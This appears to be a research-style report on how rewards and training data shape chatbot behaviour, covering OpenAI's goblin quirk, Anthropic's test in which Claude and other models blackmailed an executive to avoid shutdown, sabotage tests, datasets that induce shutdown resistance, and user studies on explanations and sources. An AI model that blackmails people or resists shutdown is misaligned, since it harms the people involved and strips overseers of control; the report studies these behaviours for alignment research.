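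A few months later GPT-5.4 used the words even more, and this time OpenAI noticed that they clustered in responses using Nerdy, one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy gave the model extra instructions to be playful and "undercut pretension". It accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins, which made them about 78 times as frequent per response with Nerdy as without it. OpenAI reasoned that the mentions would have been more evenly spread if the model had simply picked up an internet fashion.

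Playful instructions could explain some of the clustering, but not why the habit grew from one model to the next. OpenAI therefore examined reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score for each attempt. It used Codex, its coding assistant, to compare outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that did not. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs that mentioned the creatures. Comparing outputs for the same task was sensible, because a request for a fantasy story will produce more goblins whatever the reward. But the percentage counts datasets, so it doesn't show how much higher the scores were.

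The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, yet a third of the goblins appeared in other responses. OpenAI tracked both kinds of response over the course of training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each. With invented numbers, they might have gone from 10 to 30 per thousand responses with Nerdy and from 0.1 to 0.3 without it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had probably transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour. It also described a loop that can make such a habit stronger:

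1. The reward gives high scores to playful replies.
2. Some of those replies contain goblins.
3. The model produces more goblins in its later attempts.
4. Developers reuse some of these attempts as examples for further training.
5. The model learns from the examples and becomes even more likely to mention goblins.

When OpenAI searched the training examples for GPT-5.5, it found many that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It later found others that mentioned raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

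OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often afterwards. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. It never offered the Nerdy option but still mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, so the habit no longer depended on the Nerdy instructions. As a stopgap, OpenAI told the model in Codex never to talk about goblins or similar creatures unless they were clearly relevant. According to Gizmodo's *'The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us'*, this instruction came to light when OpenAI posted a document about Codex online, and the company explained the behaviour within days.

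The evidence that the reward caused the goblin mentions is strong but indirect. OpenAI could test this directly by training the same model with and without the reward and comparing how often goblins appear in the answers, but it reports no such experiment. Its lasting fix was to remove the reward and filter creature words out of the training data. If goblins appear less often in later models' answers, it will be hard to tell how much each change contributed.

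### Why a list of matching documents would have missed the reward

Suppose a user had received an answer about tax software that mentioned a "little goblin" in the code, and run it through a tool that finds verbatim matches in the training data. The tool would probably have found fairy tales, game guides and fantasy novels. The model learned from such texts what a goblin is and how people use the word. But earlier models had presumably learned from similar texts without developing the habit, so the texts don't explain why the habit appeared when it did.

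The change was in a reward, which word matching and estimates of each document's influence cannot find. OpenAI found it by comparing the scores of different outputs, but users cannot see the scores or the rejected outputs.

A search that also covered post-training data might have found the goblin-filled examples that OpenAI discovered. They would have been a useful clue, since reusing them may have strengthened the habit. But a model had written them, so the user would not have found a human author and would still not have known why that model mentioned so many goblins. The design of the reward is the human contribution that best explains the habit, and Jaron Lanier's proposal to show people the writing behind an answer has no obvious way to display it.

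### Blackmail in a test of Claude

In a 2025 test, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 access to a fictional company's email. The messages showed that an executive named Kyle was about to shut the AI system down and was having an affair. Claude threatened to expose the affair in 96 per cent of runs, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026). Models from other companies behaved similarly. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash also made the threat in 96 per cent of runs, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did so in 79 per cent.

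These figures are not estimates of how often chatbots blackmail people. Anthropic explains in *Agentic Misalignment* that it deliberately left the models no other way to achieve their goals, and that it knew of no such cases in real use at the time.

In May 2026 Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, a technical post from Anthropic, considered three explanations:

- **Faulty rewards:** the training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless had accidentally encouraged the behaviour.
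- **Spillover:** other training, such as training for technical skills, had affected Claude's conduct in an unintended way.
- **A gap in safety training:** Claude had not learned how to act in situations like this one, so it fell back on what pretraining had led it to expect of an AI.

They concluded that the gap was largely responsible. Most of the relevant training consisted of ordinary chats, in which Claude had no tools such as an email account. They thought the model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way it had learned in pretraining that an AI character would. For this to happen, pretraining had to give the model a bad expectation, and safety training had to leave it in place.

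Kutasov and colleagues changed the AI's name in a different test, in which a different model, Claude Sonnet 4, could sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved much more often under randomly chosen names than under the name Claude, although it still misbehaved quite often as Claude. This fits the idea that safety training had attached good behaviour partly to a character called Claude, but it doesn't show which pretraining texts shaped the model's behaviour under other names.

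The researchers also tried changing the model's expectations. They took a model that had completed only pretraining and trained it on AI-written stories about an AI that follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave. The stories were not specifically about blackmail. After some ordinary chat training, this model misbehaved significantly less than one that had not been trained on the stories.

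Training on a larger collection that combined stories with documents about the constitution reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. Because the collection included those documents, the fall can't be attributed to the stories alone. In a separate comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to other documents cut misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Most of these experiments used Sonnet 4, Haiku 4.5 or their pretrained versions, so the starting rate of 65 per cent is not comparable with the 96 per cent for Opus 4.

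Anthropic tested whether post-training was encouraging the behaviour by running a reduced version of that training on a smaller model. *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter Anthropic post for the public, reports that misbehaviour fell slightly and then levelled off. If the rewards had been causing the misbehaviour, it should have risen. But the run concentrated on safety training, so it is weaker evidence that the behaviour did not spill over from training in skills such as coding.

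### From the technical post to the headlines

Anthropic also summarised the finding on X, where it wrote that it believed the "original source" of the blackmail was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". In the next sentence, it added that its post-training had made the behaviour neither worse nor better. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quoted both sentences. Leistner's Euronews article, *Anthropic says 'evil AI' stories were responsible for Claude's blackmail attempts*, quoted only the first.

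| Version | Where the behaviour came from | What safety training had to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical post | Expectations from pretraining, most likely learned through science fiction | It covered chats but left a gap for work with tools |
| Shorter public post | The pretrained model | It left the same gap |
| X, the sentence most often quoted | Internet text that portrays AI as evil | Not mentioned |
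| X, the next sentence | Not mentioned | It made the behaviour neither worse nor better |
| Euronews headline | "Evil AI" stories | Not mentioned |

The most important detail lost in the news coverage was the gap in safety training. Readers of the technical post would learn that Anthropic had trained Claude mainly for conversation and then tested it on work with tools, so the obvious remedy is better safety training for that kind of work. Someone who saw only the headline might think the remedy was for people to stop writing about dangerous machines. Journalists were not solely responsible, because the sentence they quoted already omitted the gap. The next sentence hints at it, but only to readers who know that post-training was supposed to make the behaviour less likely.

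The wording also became more certain as the claim spread. Kutasov and colleagues wrote that the model had "most likely" learned its expectations through science fiction, and the company wrote "we believe" on X. Euronews wrote in its headline that the stories "were responsible", though it attributed this to Anthropic. The Next Web dropped the word "original" when it quoted the sentence from X, which removed a hint that later stages of training might have played a part.

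The articles were often more careful than their headlines. The Next Web said that the scenario was artificial and that the explanation might be incomplete. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) discussed post-training within a few sentences. But IFLScience described the experiment with changed names as a blackmail test, when it involved sabotage, and reported that another name made the model "a bit more likely" to misbehave, when the difference was large.

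Anthropic's shorter post explains the gap, which the sentence on X leaves out, but never names evil-AI stories as the source. A reader who went to the post to check the claim on X would not have found it there.

### Adding good stories and removing bad ones

The story experiments varied the number of stories about good AI that a model saw, without changing the stories about bad AI. They show that pretraining-style text about AI can affect behaviour in these tests, but not that text about evil AI caused the original behaviour. Stories about good AI might reduce blackmail whatever had caused it.

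For their most efficient remedy, Kutasov and colleagues trained Sonnet 4 on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives careful advice. Average misbehaviour across three tests fell from 22 per cent to about 1 per cent. These conversations aren't stories about AI, so the drop is little evidence of whether such stories caused the misbehaviour.

*Anthropic's focus on hyperstition*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the sentence on X went beyond the research. "Hyperstition" here means the idea that writing about dangerous AI helps to bring it about. In the comments, the essay's author offers two other explanations that fit the same results. Claude might have drawn on stories in which humans blackmail each other and played an employee facing dismissal, or reinforcement learning might have given it a weak tendency to seek power. In either case, training on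 many stories about well-behaved AI could have overridden the behaviour.

Another participant replied that the experiments are still useful evidence, because they show that expectations from pretraining affect the model even after further training. That seems right, so the essay is too harsh in calling the research only "vaguely related". Several companies' models resorted to blackmail, which also suggests a common cause, and all of them learned from large amounts of internet text. But that text also contains many accounts of people blackmailing each other, so the evidence for pretraining as a source is better than the evidence for evil-AI stories in particular.

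A more direct test is to remove the suspected texts and retrain the model. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did something close to this with models of 6.9 billion weights. They trained one model on ordinary text. For another, they filtered out most discussion of AI, along with negative portrayals of intelligent machines such as HAL 9000, and replaced it with other text from the same collection. The filter removed about 9 per cent of the pretraining data. They trained two more models on ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1 per cent of the total, that showed AI systems behaving either badly or well.

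Each model then answered thousands of questions about what an AI should do in a risky situation, choosing between a good option and a bad one. The researchers wrote the artificial documents to match one set of questions, based on articles and similar sources, and held out another set, based on textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option before any post-training.

| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
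|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing the text reduced bad choices, which supports Anthropic's suspicion in a way that adding good stories cannot. But the filter also removed neutral and favourable discussion of AI, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of stories about evil machines. Adding bad examples had a small effect on one set of questions and none on the other. A model that picked at random would choose the bad option half the time, so even 51 per cent is not a clear preference for bad behaviour.

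Once all four models had gone through the same post-training, the one trained on extra documents about bad AI chose the bad option less often than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to correct. But when they added these documents only towards the end of pretraining, some of the harm persisted after post-training. The effect of a story may therefore depend on when the model learns from it and what training follows.

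The researchers could afford only one training run for each condition, so chance differences between runs may account for some of the smaller gaps. Their models were also too limited for a test like the one with Kyle's email. To settle whether texts about evil AI led Claude to blackmail, Anthropic would have to replace only those texts with similar ones on other subjects, then repeat pretraining, post-training and the blackmail test. Another run without stories of human blackmail would test the main rival explanation. Each run would require pretraining a large model again, which is probably too expensive just to explain one behaviour.

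### What readers may have understood

The press retold the goblin story fairly accurately, perhaps because its main cause fits in one sentence, which is that OpenAI accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning goblins. Engadget's headline, *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, kept most of this. 9to5Mac left out the accident and wrote that OpenAI "needed to 'reward' the model" to encourage mythical metaphors, although OpenAI had written that it did so "unknowingly". Anthropic's explanation was harder to shorten because half of it concerned something missing from training, which makes a less interesting headline than an evil robot. With only two cases, though, these reasons for the difference are a guess.

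Neither company measured what readers understood. A person who thinks chatbots look things up might have taken the blackmail headlines to mean that Claude found a story and copied it. A reader of 9to5Mac might have concluded that OpenAI wanted goblins. These misreadings are plausible, but comparing articles can't show how many people made them. The cases are also a poor sample of odd behaviour, since companies choose which oddities to explain in public. Outsiders can't check the rewards or the training data.

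Researchers could test this by giving randomly chosen groups a headline, both sentences from X, or a plain summary of the technical post, then asking what caused the blackmail, what would prevent it, and how likely it is in ordinary use. They could also ask the same participants to judge a mix of right and wrong chatbot answers, to see whether the explanation affected their reliance. Fully understanding the goblin story would probably not help readers with that task, because an out-of-place mention of a goblin is easy to spot and is unrelated to whether the rest of the answer is true.

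## Experiments that show people training data

Several experiments have measured how people respond to information about training data, which OpenAI and Anthropic did not measure. Most of the experiments used classifiers, programs that sort cases into fixed categories, such as happy and sad faces. Classifiers are older and simpler than chatbots, and their training data usually consist of cases labeled with the right answer.

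In some experiments, participants saw a description of the whole dataset, such as how many people it covered and who had labelled it. In others, they saw a few training items that resembled the case they had to decide. A description can warn people about a system before they use it. Similar items are more likely to help them tell a right answer from a wrong one, because the items change with each case while the description stays the same.

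### Descriptions of a whole dataset

In *Data-Centric Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2021) turned the kind of documentation that specialists write for datasets into questions and answers for ordinary users. The answers covered how the developers collected the data, which groups of people it included, what it was suitable for and what problems it had.

Researchers first showed a draft description of training data to 17 people, 15 of whom worked outside machine learning. Nine did not know that machine-learning systems could be unfair, and one reasoned that a computer program should be fair because computers are accurate. Sixteen thought such descriptions could affect their trust in a system.

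In the main study, 27 people read about four imaginary systems. Ten of them had no background in computing or engineering. The descriptions for a university admissions system and a system that identified speakers showed fairly balanced data. Those for a system that advised on bail and one that read facial expressions contained warning signs, such as small samples, an uneven mix of races and genders, and past problems with the data.

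Participants trusted the systems with balanced data more, with a median score of 31 against 26.5 on a scale from 6 to 42, and rated them as fairer, at 22.5 against 17.5 on a scale from 4 to 28. But the warning signs always appeared with bail and facial expressions, which people might distrust whatever the data looked like. The study also had no group without a description, so it couldn't test whether reading one raised or lowered trust.

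In interviews, all 27 participants said the descriptions had affected their trust. For 22, the effect depended on the content, but the other five trusted the systems more just because someone had provided a description. A company could gain the trust of people like these five even by describing poor data.

One participant lost trust in the system after learning that workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, had processed some of the data. This person had assumed that a clever algorithm did it. Jaron Lanier wants people to see the human work behind AI and hopes they will appreciate it. This participant reacted differently, though the reaction may be reasonable.

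A machine-learning specialist in the first study worried that the public would not understand the descriptions. Beginners in the second study said the descriptions gave them a good idea of the data, and their ratings were as high as the experts'. Neither study tested whether people understood the descriptions correctly.

All 27 participants in the main study wanted a description of the training data for systems that make high-stakes decisions, such as bail or admissions, but 22 thought it unnecessary for low-stakes ones, such as video recommendations. Eleven said that the importance of the system would affect how carefully they read the description. Anik and Bunt did not compare how people used a description at different stakes, so these results only show people's opinions about when one would be useful. A chatbot answers both trivial and serious questions in the same window, so its developer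 can't easily show the description only for the serious ones.

Chen and Sundar (2023), in *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, ran a larger experiment with 430 people and a fictional system called Emotion Reader. Participants saw a sample of its training data, faces labelled as happy or sad. Half the participants saw only correct labels, and the other half saw a sample in which 50 per cent of the labels were wrong. Some participants then saw the system classify four new faces, two white and two Black. It either got all four right or got only the white faces right.

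Participants easily noticed the bad labels. Those who saw correct labels rated the data about three points more credible on a seven-point scale than those who saw bad ones. The table shows how people's belief in the system's competence, also on a seven-point scale, varied with how credible they found the data.

| What participants saw the system do | Trust if they found the data less credible | Trust if they found the data more credible |
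|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.37 | 5.62 |
| Classify all four faces correctly | 4.61 | 5.75 |
| Misclassify both Black faces | 3.53 | 3.66 |

The training data mattered most to people who had no other information about the system. Once people had seen racially biased results, the credibility of the data barely affected how competent they thought the system was.

Even among participants who had seen the biased results, Chen and Sundar estimate that good labels made the data seem more credible and so raised how willing people said they were to act on the system's advice by 1.4 to 1.8 points. They warn that this could encourage people to trust a system too much despite obvious errors. Participants had seen only four results, so some may have attributed the errors to chance. The experiment also measured only stated willingness, not whether people actually relied on the system.

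### Noticing a skewed dataset

In *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025), Chen and Sundar, now joined by Eunchae Jang, tested a fault that is harder to spot than a sad label on a smiling face. The labels in their training samples were correct, but the mix of faces was skewed. In one version, the happy faces were mostly white and the sad faces mostly Black, so a system could learn to use race as a sign of emotion.

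Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* describes three experiments with 769 people. Participants said whether they thought the AI system treated every racial group equally, and most did not notice any bias. They did no better when the training data they saw contained only white faces. In the third experiment, which had equal numbers of Black and white participants, Black participants were more likely to notice the bias, though often only when the sad faces were Black.

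People mainly recognised the problem when they saw the system make biased mistakes. The participants could presumably tell a happy face from a sad one, so they could read each training item correctly and still miss the pattern across the items. This is a difficulty for any proposal to explain a chatbot by its training data, because if a pattern across thousands of texts causes an answer, someone who reads three of them closely may learn nothing about it.

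People do respond when a developer points out a property of the data. *Communicating and combating algorithmic bias* (2024), an experiment with 597 people, found that signs of racial diversity in the training data or among its labellers were associated with higher expectations of fairness and more trust. A developer could therefore alert users to a skew they would otherwise miss, but one who wants to be trusted is more likely to point out a strength.

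Descriptions of training data are even less likely to help people judge a chatbot's answers. Someone who read Anthropic's summary of the training content for Claude Opus 5 might reasonably conclude that the model is more reliable on popular subjects than obscure ones, but they couldn't tell from the summary which of two answers about a popular subject was wrong.

### The two most similar cases

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) showed people training items chosen for each decision. This is Valerie Chen, not the Chen who ran the experiments with faces. Half of the 26 participants read short profiles of Americans and judged whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. The other half read online biographies and chose each person's profession from five options.

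After some practice, each participant decided 16 cases alone. They then decided the same 16 again with the help of a classifier, which was wrong about six of them. For eight cases, they saw which features, such as a person's age or particular words in a biography, had contributed most to the classifier's prediction. For the other eight, they saw the two most similar people in the training data, along with the classifier's prediction and the true answer for each.

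The table shows how often participants were right. The rows for right and wrong predictions are calculated from Chen and colleagues' counts.

| Cases | Alone | With highlighted features | With two training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, prediction right | 73% | 86% | 91% |
| Income, prediction wrong | 41% | 18% | 38% |
| Income, all cases | 61% | 61% | 71% |
| Profession, prediction right | 68% | 89% | 85% |
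| Profession, prediction wrong | 47% | 23% | 49% |
| Profession, all cases | 60% | 64% | 71% |

People who saw highlighted features accepted more of the correct predictions but also made many more mistakes when the prediction was wrong. Seeing training examples improved their acceptance of correct predictions about as much, without the extra mistakes. With these examples, their overall accuracy was 71 per cent, higher than their unaided accuracy and the classifier's 62.5 per cent.

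These results are promising, but the study was small. Each figure for wrong predictions shown with an explanation is based on 39 decisions, and Chen and colleagues describe their statistics as exploratory. The improvement over working alone was statistically significant in the profession task and narrowly missed significance in the income task. Most participants were not lay people, as 73 per cent used machine learning often or considered themselves experts. Nobody saw a prediction without an explanation, so part of the improvement when predictions were right may have come from the prediction alone.

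The counts also suggest that the advantage on wrong predictions came mainly from cases where the classifier had been wrong about both of the similar people shown as training examples. Participants with training examples faced 78 wrong predictions. In 23 of these cases, the classifier had been wrong about both examples, and participants gave the right answer 20 times. In the other 55 cases, they were right only 14 times, or 25 per cent, which is hardly better than the 21 per cent with highlighted features. The comparison is rough, because the 23 cases may have been easier in other ways. But in this experiment, whenever the classifier had been wrong about both examples, its prediction was also wrong.

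Chen and colleagues asked participants to think aloud, and their comments support this reading. Most people who saw two errors were eager to reject the prediction and felt surer of their own view. When only one example was wrong, participants compared the cases more carefully. One said they trusted the true answers for the similar people more than the AI's predictions.

Participants also learned from the content of the examples, but only in a handful of cases. In one, the classifier predicted "teacher", but a participant noticed that the biography and both examples mentioned "sophisticated" art venues. Both examples were biographies of professors, and the participant correctly rejected the prediction. This is close to what advocates of showing training data hope for, since the participant used other people's biographies to understand the one in front of them.

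Highlighted features seem to have interfered with people's own judgement. One participant said the coloured words led them to scan the text instead of reading more of it. In eight income cases, people with highlighted features switched from a correct answer to the classifier's wrong one. In five of these, they said they weren't sure of their own view and deferred to the AI.

People were poor judges of which explanation helped them. Eleven preferred the features and ten preferred the examples, but seven of those eleven were more accurate with examples. A company that chose a design by asking users which they preferred could easily pick the worse one.

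The five people who had done worst alone are of particular interest because chatbot users often ask about things they know little about. Their accuracy rose from 43.8 to 52.5 per cent with examples. Some of that rise would be expected even without the examples, because people picked for low scores tend to score higher the next time. They would also have done better if they had accepted every prediction.

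Yang, Huang and colleagues (2020) had already compared predictions with and without explanations in *How Do Visual Explanations Foster End Users’ Appropriate Trust in Machine Learning?* The participants were 33 staff members at a US national laboratory, 17 of whom had no background in machine learning or data analysis. In each trial, a classifier named the species of a leaf, and participants decided whether to follow it. The classifier was wrong in 7 of every 27 trials. In some trials participants saw only the leaf and the prediction. In others they also saw similar leaves from the training data with their correct names, either as photographs or as charts of measurements such as elongation.

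The examples helped people follow right predictions and reject wrong ones. Yang and colleagues report that appropriate reliance, which they call appropriate trust, rose by 0.84 standard deviations and over-reliance fell by 1.01. A standard deviation is a unit based on how much results vary, and an effect of 0.8 is conventionally considered large. Photographs worked much better than charts. Results did not clearly differ between experts and non-experts, which makes this study better evidence about lay people than the study of incomes and professions.

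The photographs helped because someone who can't name a hazel leaf can still see whether a leaf looks like one labelled "hazel". Participants could do part of the task themselves by comparing leaves with the training data. They also learned after every decision whether the classifier had been right, which helped them work out when to trust it. Chatbot users seldom get such prompt feedback.

### From labelled examples to web text

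A tool that shows a chatbot's training text could look much like these displays, with an answer next to similar items, but it would lack several things that made the examples useful.

The incomes came from census data and the leaves had known species, so participants could treat the label on each example as true. Most of a chatbot's training text has no such label. Suppose a chatbot repeats the myth that people use only ten per cent of their brains, and a tool finds five web pages that say the same. With no label marking the pages as false, a user who reasoned as the participants did with leaves would see five sources in agreement and accept the error.

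Participants caught most of the classifier's errors when they could see that it had failed on two similar people. Chen and colleagues point to an earlier experiment by Wang and Yin, who used only examples that the classifier had got right and found no evidence that examples were better than highlighted features. The two experiments differed in other ways, but the contrast fits the idea that much of the benefit of examples comes from seeing the classifier's mistakes. A passage from the web doesn't show how often the chatbot gets similar questions wrong.

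A developer could offer something similar for a chatbot by showing how it had answered comparable test questions with known answers. If a user asked about a drug dose, the display might show two other dose questions that the chatbot had got wrong. This wouldn't show where the answer came from, but it would keep the part that seems to have helped people most.

The classifier studies looked for training cases similar to the one being classified, whatever their labels, so the examples could contradict the prediction. OLMoTrace, by contrast, mostly finds pages that agree with the chatbot. A search based on the user's question could find passages that give different answers, but it would be less likely to find the text that led the chatbot to its own answer.

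Neither study tested whether the examples had caused the prediction. Valerie Chen's team measured only how similar the cases were. Yang's team chose examples using the classifier's internal measurements, so the examples reflected more closely how the classifier worked, but the team did not remove any of the leaves and retrain it to see whether its predictions changed. The studies therefore provide evidence that showing people similar cases helps, but little evidence about whether an accurate causal explanation would help.

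Influence could be the wrong way to choose which training examples to show people if the aim is to help them catch errors. Barshan and colleagues found that the most influential examples are often mislabelled, and a mislabelled leaf would only mislead a member of the public who was comparing leaves. A typical hazel leaf with the right name would be more useful, even if removing it from the training data would not change the model's answer.

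### A trial with a small language model

One small experiment used a system much closer to a chatbot. For the master's thesis *Find By Idea* at Hasselt University in Belgium, Martens (2025) built a tool that shows users the training items most similar to their conversation. A small version of Meta's Llama model answered users' questions. Martens had trained it further on 32 question-and-answer pairs about the Academy Awards, NASA and the Nobel Prizes.

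The tool displayed the three most similar items on a gold, silver and bronze podium, each with its source and a similarity percentage. Twenty people asked the model six questions with the tool and six without it, then rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted each answer to be correct. In each set, one question appeared twice in the training data with different answers, and the model always gave the wrong one.

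| Average trust, 1 to 5 | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Questions without conflicting training items | 2.99 | 4.75 |
| Questions with conflicting items, answered wrongly | 3.18 | 3.06 |

Without the tool, people trusted wrong and correct answers about equally. With it, they trusted the wrong answers much less than the correct ones, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Martens concludes that the tool made trust more appropriate, which is fair if judged only by that gap.

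But almost all of the gap came from greater trust in the answers with no conflict behind them. Average trust in the wrong answers fell by only 0.12 points. Without the tool, most people had been unsure about all the answers. With it, ratings of the wrong answers varied widely. Some people were sure the answer was wrong and gave it a 1, others were undecided and gave it a 3, and a few still gave it a 5.

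Participants copied the model's answer into a form and then rated it. The experiment compared those ratings, so it measured trust rather than reliance.

Many of the people who missed the conflict looked only at the gold item, because the silver and bronze ones were usually irrelevant, so they overlooked a different answer in the silver item. The most common reason for noticing the conflict was that the gold item came from an unfamiliar source. For some, the source was "chatgpt.com", which made them certain that the answer was false, but few web pages give such a clear reason for doubt.

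Some participants also believed that the similarity percentage showed how confident the model was in its answer, even after an explanation. To them, a wrong answer that closely matched a wrong training item would look almost certain. All the participants had used language models before, most of them several times a week, so inexperience doesn't explain the mistake.

The design made the tool's task unusually easy. The events in the questions took place after the model's pretraining, so the model almost certainly learned the answers from the 32 items. A similar item was therefore very likely to have caused the answer, which is often not true of a full-scale chatbot. Every question also had an item that asked the same thing and usually contained the right answer, so people who trusted the model more after seeing that item were in effect checking the model's answer against one that was usually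 correct.

Most of the 20 participants were between 18 and 26 and came from around a university, and the main comparison includes only 17 ratings of each kind. None of the experiments described so far showed lay people what had influenced a full-scale chatbot's answer and then counted how many errors they caught. A larger experiment could do this, using a chatbot with published training data and a mixture of right and wrong answers. Some lay participants would see only the answer, while others would also see training passages that matched it, passages that influenced it, or passages merely on the same subject. If people accepted just as many wrong answers with the merely related passages as with the influential ones, it would suggest that seeing any supporting text was enough to persuade them.

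### Guessing a model's behaviour from its training data

Such an experiment would also depend on whether people can see how a training text leads to a behaviour. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) tested this with people who should be good at it.

Researchers used AI to search for small post-training datasets that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour in ways unrelated to their content. They found 6,575, typically with about 150 prompts and replies each. Training on one of these datasets made a model more likely to show one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown, threatening the user or writing as if it were the nineteenth century. For example, a model trained on a dataset of everyday questions unrelated to distress responded to criticism by apologising over and over.

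Ye and colleagues cite a similar case from outside the laboratory. Anthropic reported that a dataset about business skills had made Claude Opus 4.7 less honest. The company discovered this only after releasing the model.

The researchers recruited 25 people who work on machine learning and asked each to read nine datasets and choose which of the eight behaviours training on each would produce. Participants first saw ten examples from a dataset and could then open the rest. One dataset showed its behaviour openly as an attention check, and the analysis excludes four people who got it wrong.

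The remaining 21 participants were correct 63 per cent of the time. Random guesses would have been correct 50 per cent of the time, because many datasets produced several of the eight behaviours and any of these counted as correct. When only the behaviour that the dataset was designed to produce counted, participants were correct 21 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for random guesses.

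Participants did better than chance, but worse than someone who always answered that the dataset made the model more likely to resist shutdown. That answer was correct for about 67 per cent of the datasets, although participants had no way of knowing this. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86 per cent under the generous rule, partly because it often gave that answer, and 57 per cent under the strict rule.

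Participants seem to have tried, spending a median of 2.6 minutes on each dataset and opening more examples about a third of the time. They also had some sense of when they were guessing, since they were right more often when they felt more confident. They scored 24 points above chance on the datasets that AI judges found easiest to predict, but only 5 points above chance on the hardest.

Ye and colleagues did not test lay people, but there is little reason to expect them to do better than specialists. However, the datasets are not typical, because the search was designed to favour ones with surprising effects. A chatbot user would also have an easier task, because they would already know how the chatbot had behaved and would only need to connect that behaviour to the training data. For example, someone who knew about ChatGPT's goblins would have no trouble connecting them to a training example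 full of goblins.

Knowing the behaviour would hardly help with the model that kept apologising, though. A perfect causal trace would link its apologies to a set of everyday questions and answers, and the user might well decide that the tracing tool was broken. A search for matching words would probably find customer-service emails full of apologies, which would look like a much better explanation even though they didn't cause the behaviour.

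## Experiments on explanations and sources in chatbot answers

Chatbots often explain why an answer is right and sometimes link to web pages, but most don't show users their training data. Researchers have tested how lay people respond to these explanations and links, both when the answer is right and when it is wrong. The results are only indirect evidence about the effect of showing training data, because participants didn't see any.

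The most informative of these studies is by Kim and colleagues, who watched people use ChatGPT and then ran a controlled experiment on the features that seemed to matter.

### Watching people use ChatGPT

In June 2024 the researchers asked 16 people to think aloud while they each answered three questions with ChatGPT's help. Half had technical knowledge of language models. The questions covered general knowledge, mathematics, and health or law (such as whether it is illegal to collect rainwater in Colorado). Participants could send as many messages as they liked and open any links ChatGPT gave them, but the researchers asked them not to search the web themselves.

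ChatGPT's first reply was right in 34 of the 48 cases, and participants ended up agreeing with 33 of these. It was wrong in 13 cases, and they ended up agreeing with 9 of these. In the remaining case it gave no answer. Participants were about as confident when they accepted a wrong answer (6.15 out of 7) as when they accepted a right one (5.97).

Participants then retried the same questions with suggested follow-up messages, such as asking ChatGPT to explain its answer step by step or to say why it might be wrong. Only 3 of 47 final answers changed, all from wrong to right. Confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8, so more conversation raised people's confidence in their existing answers more often than it changed them.

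Some people caught mistakes by noticing contradictions. According to one reply, Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more times than Tokyo, but each city had hosted them twice. Checking sources also helped. In 11 cases over both rounds, participants answered correctly even though ChatGPT's answer was wrong, and in 7 of these they had checked a source. In a problem about doubling grains of rice on each square of a Go board, ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong. One participant accepted its answer at first but spotted the error after checking the sources.

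Many participants believed that ChatGPT's explanations described, at least roughly, how it had reached its answers. One participant considered a citation an explanation in itself, because it implies that the information came from that source.

### Right and wrong answers from Theta

For the main experiment, Kim and colleagues recruited 308 US adults in August 2024 and published their analysis plan in advance. They made up a chatbot called Theta, which was later used in the experiment with the three videos. Participants answered eight questions, each with two possible answers, and saw Theta's reply to every question.

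Four of the replies were right and four were wrong. In each set of four, one reply gave only the answer, one added a paragraph of explanation, one added three links, and one added both. The researchers randomly matched questions with types of reply. They didn't tell participants how often Theta was right, or whether their own answers were correct.

The table shows how often participants gave the right answer.

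| Theta's answer | Neither | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong | 21.8% | 17.2% | 31.8% | 23.1% |

Each question had only two options, so the 21.8 per cent means that people accepted 78.2 per cent of the wrong answers shown with nothing else.

Explanations led people to accept 11 percentage points more of the right answers, but also nearly 5 points more of the wrong ones. Sources were more useful, raising acceptance of right answers by about 6 points and lowering acceptance of wrong ones by 10. The difference between these two effects was statistically significant, but the researchers do not list the rise for right answers among their significant effects. When Theta gave both explanations and sources, most of the drop in acceptance of wrong answers disappeared.

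Explanations and sources also made people more confident in wrong answers. Average confidence rose from 4.92 out of 7 with neither to 5.47 with an explanation, 5.43 with sources and 5.61 with both. When Theta gave a wrong answer alone, 65.3 per cent of people wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask, compared with 27.6 per cent when it also gave an explanation. The explanation seems to have satisfied people who had good reason to keep asking.

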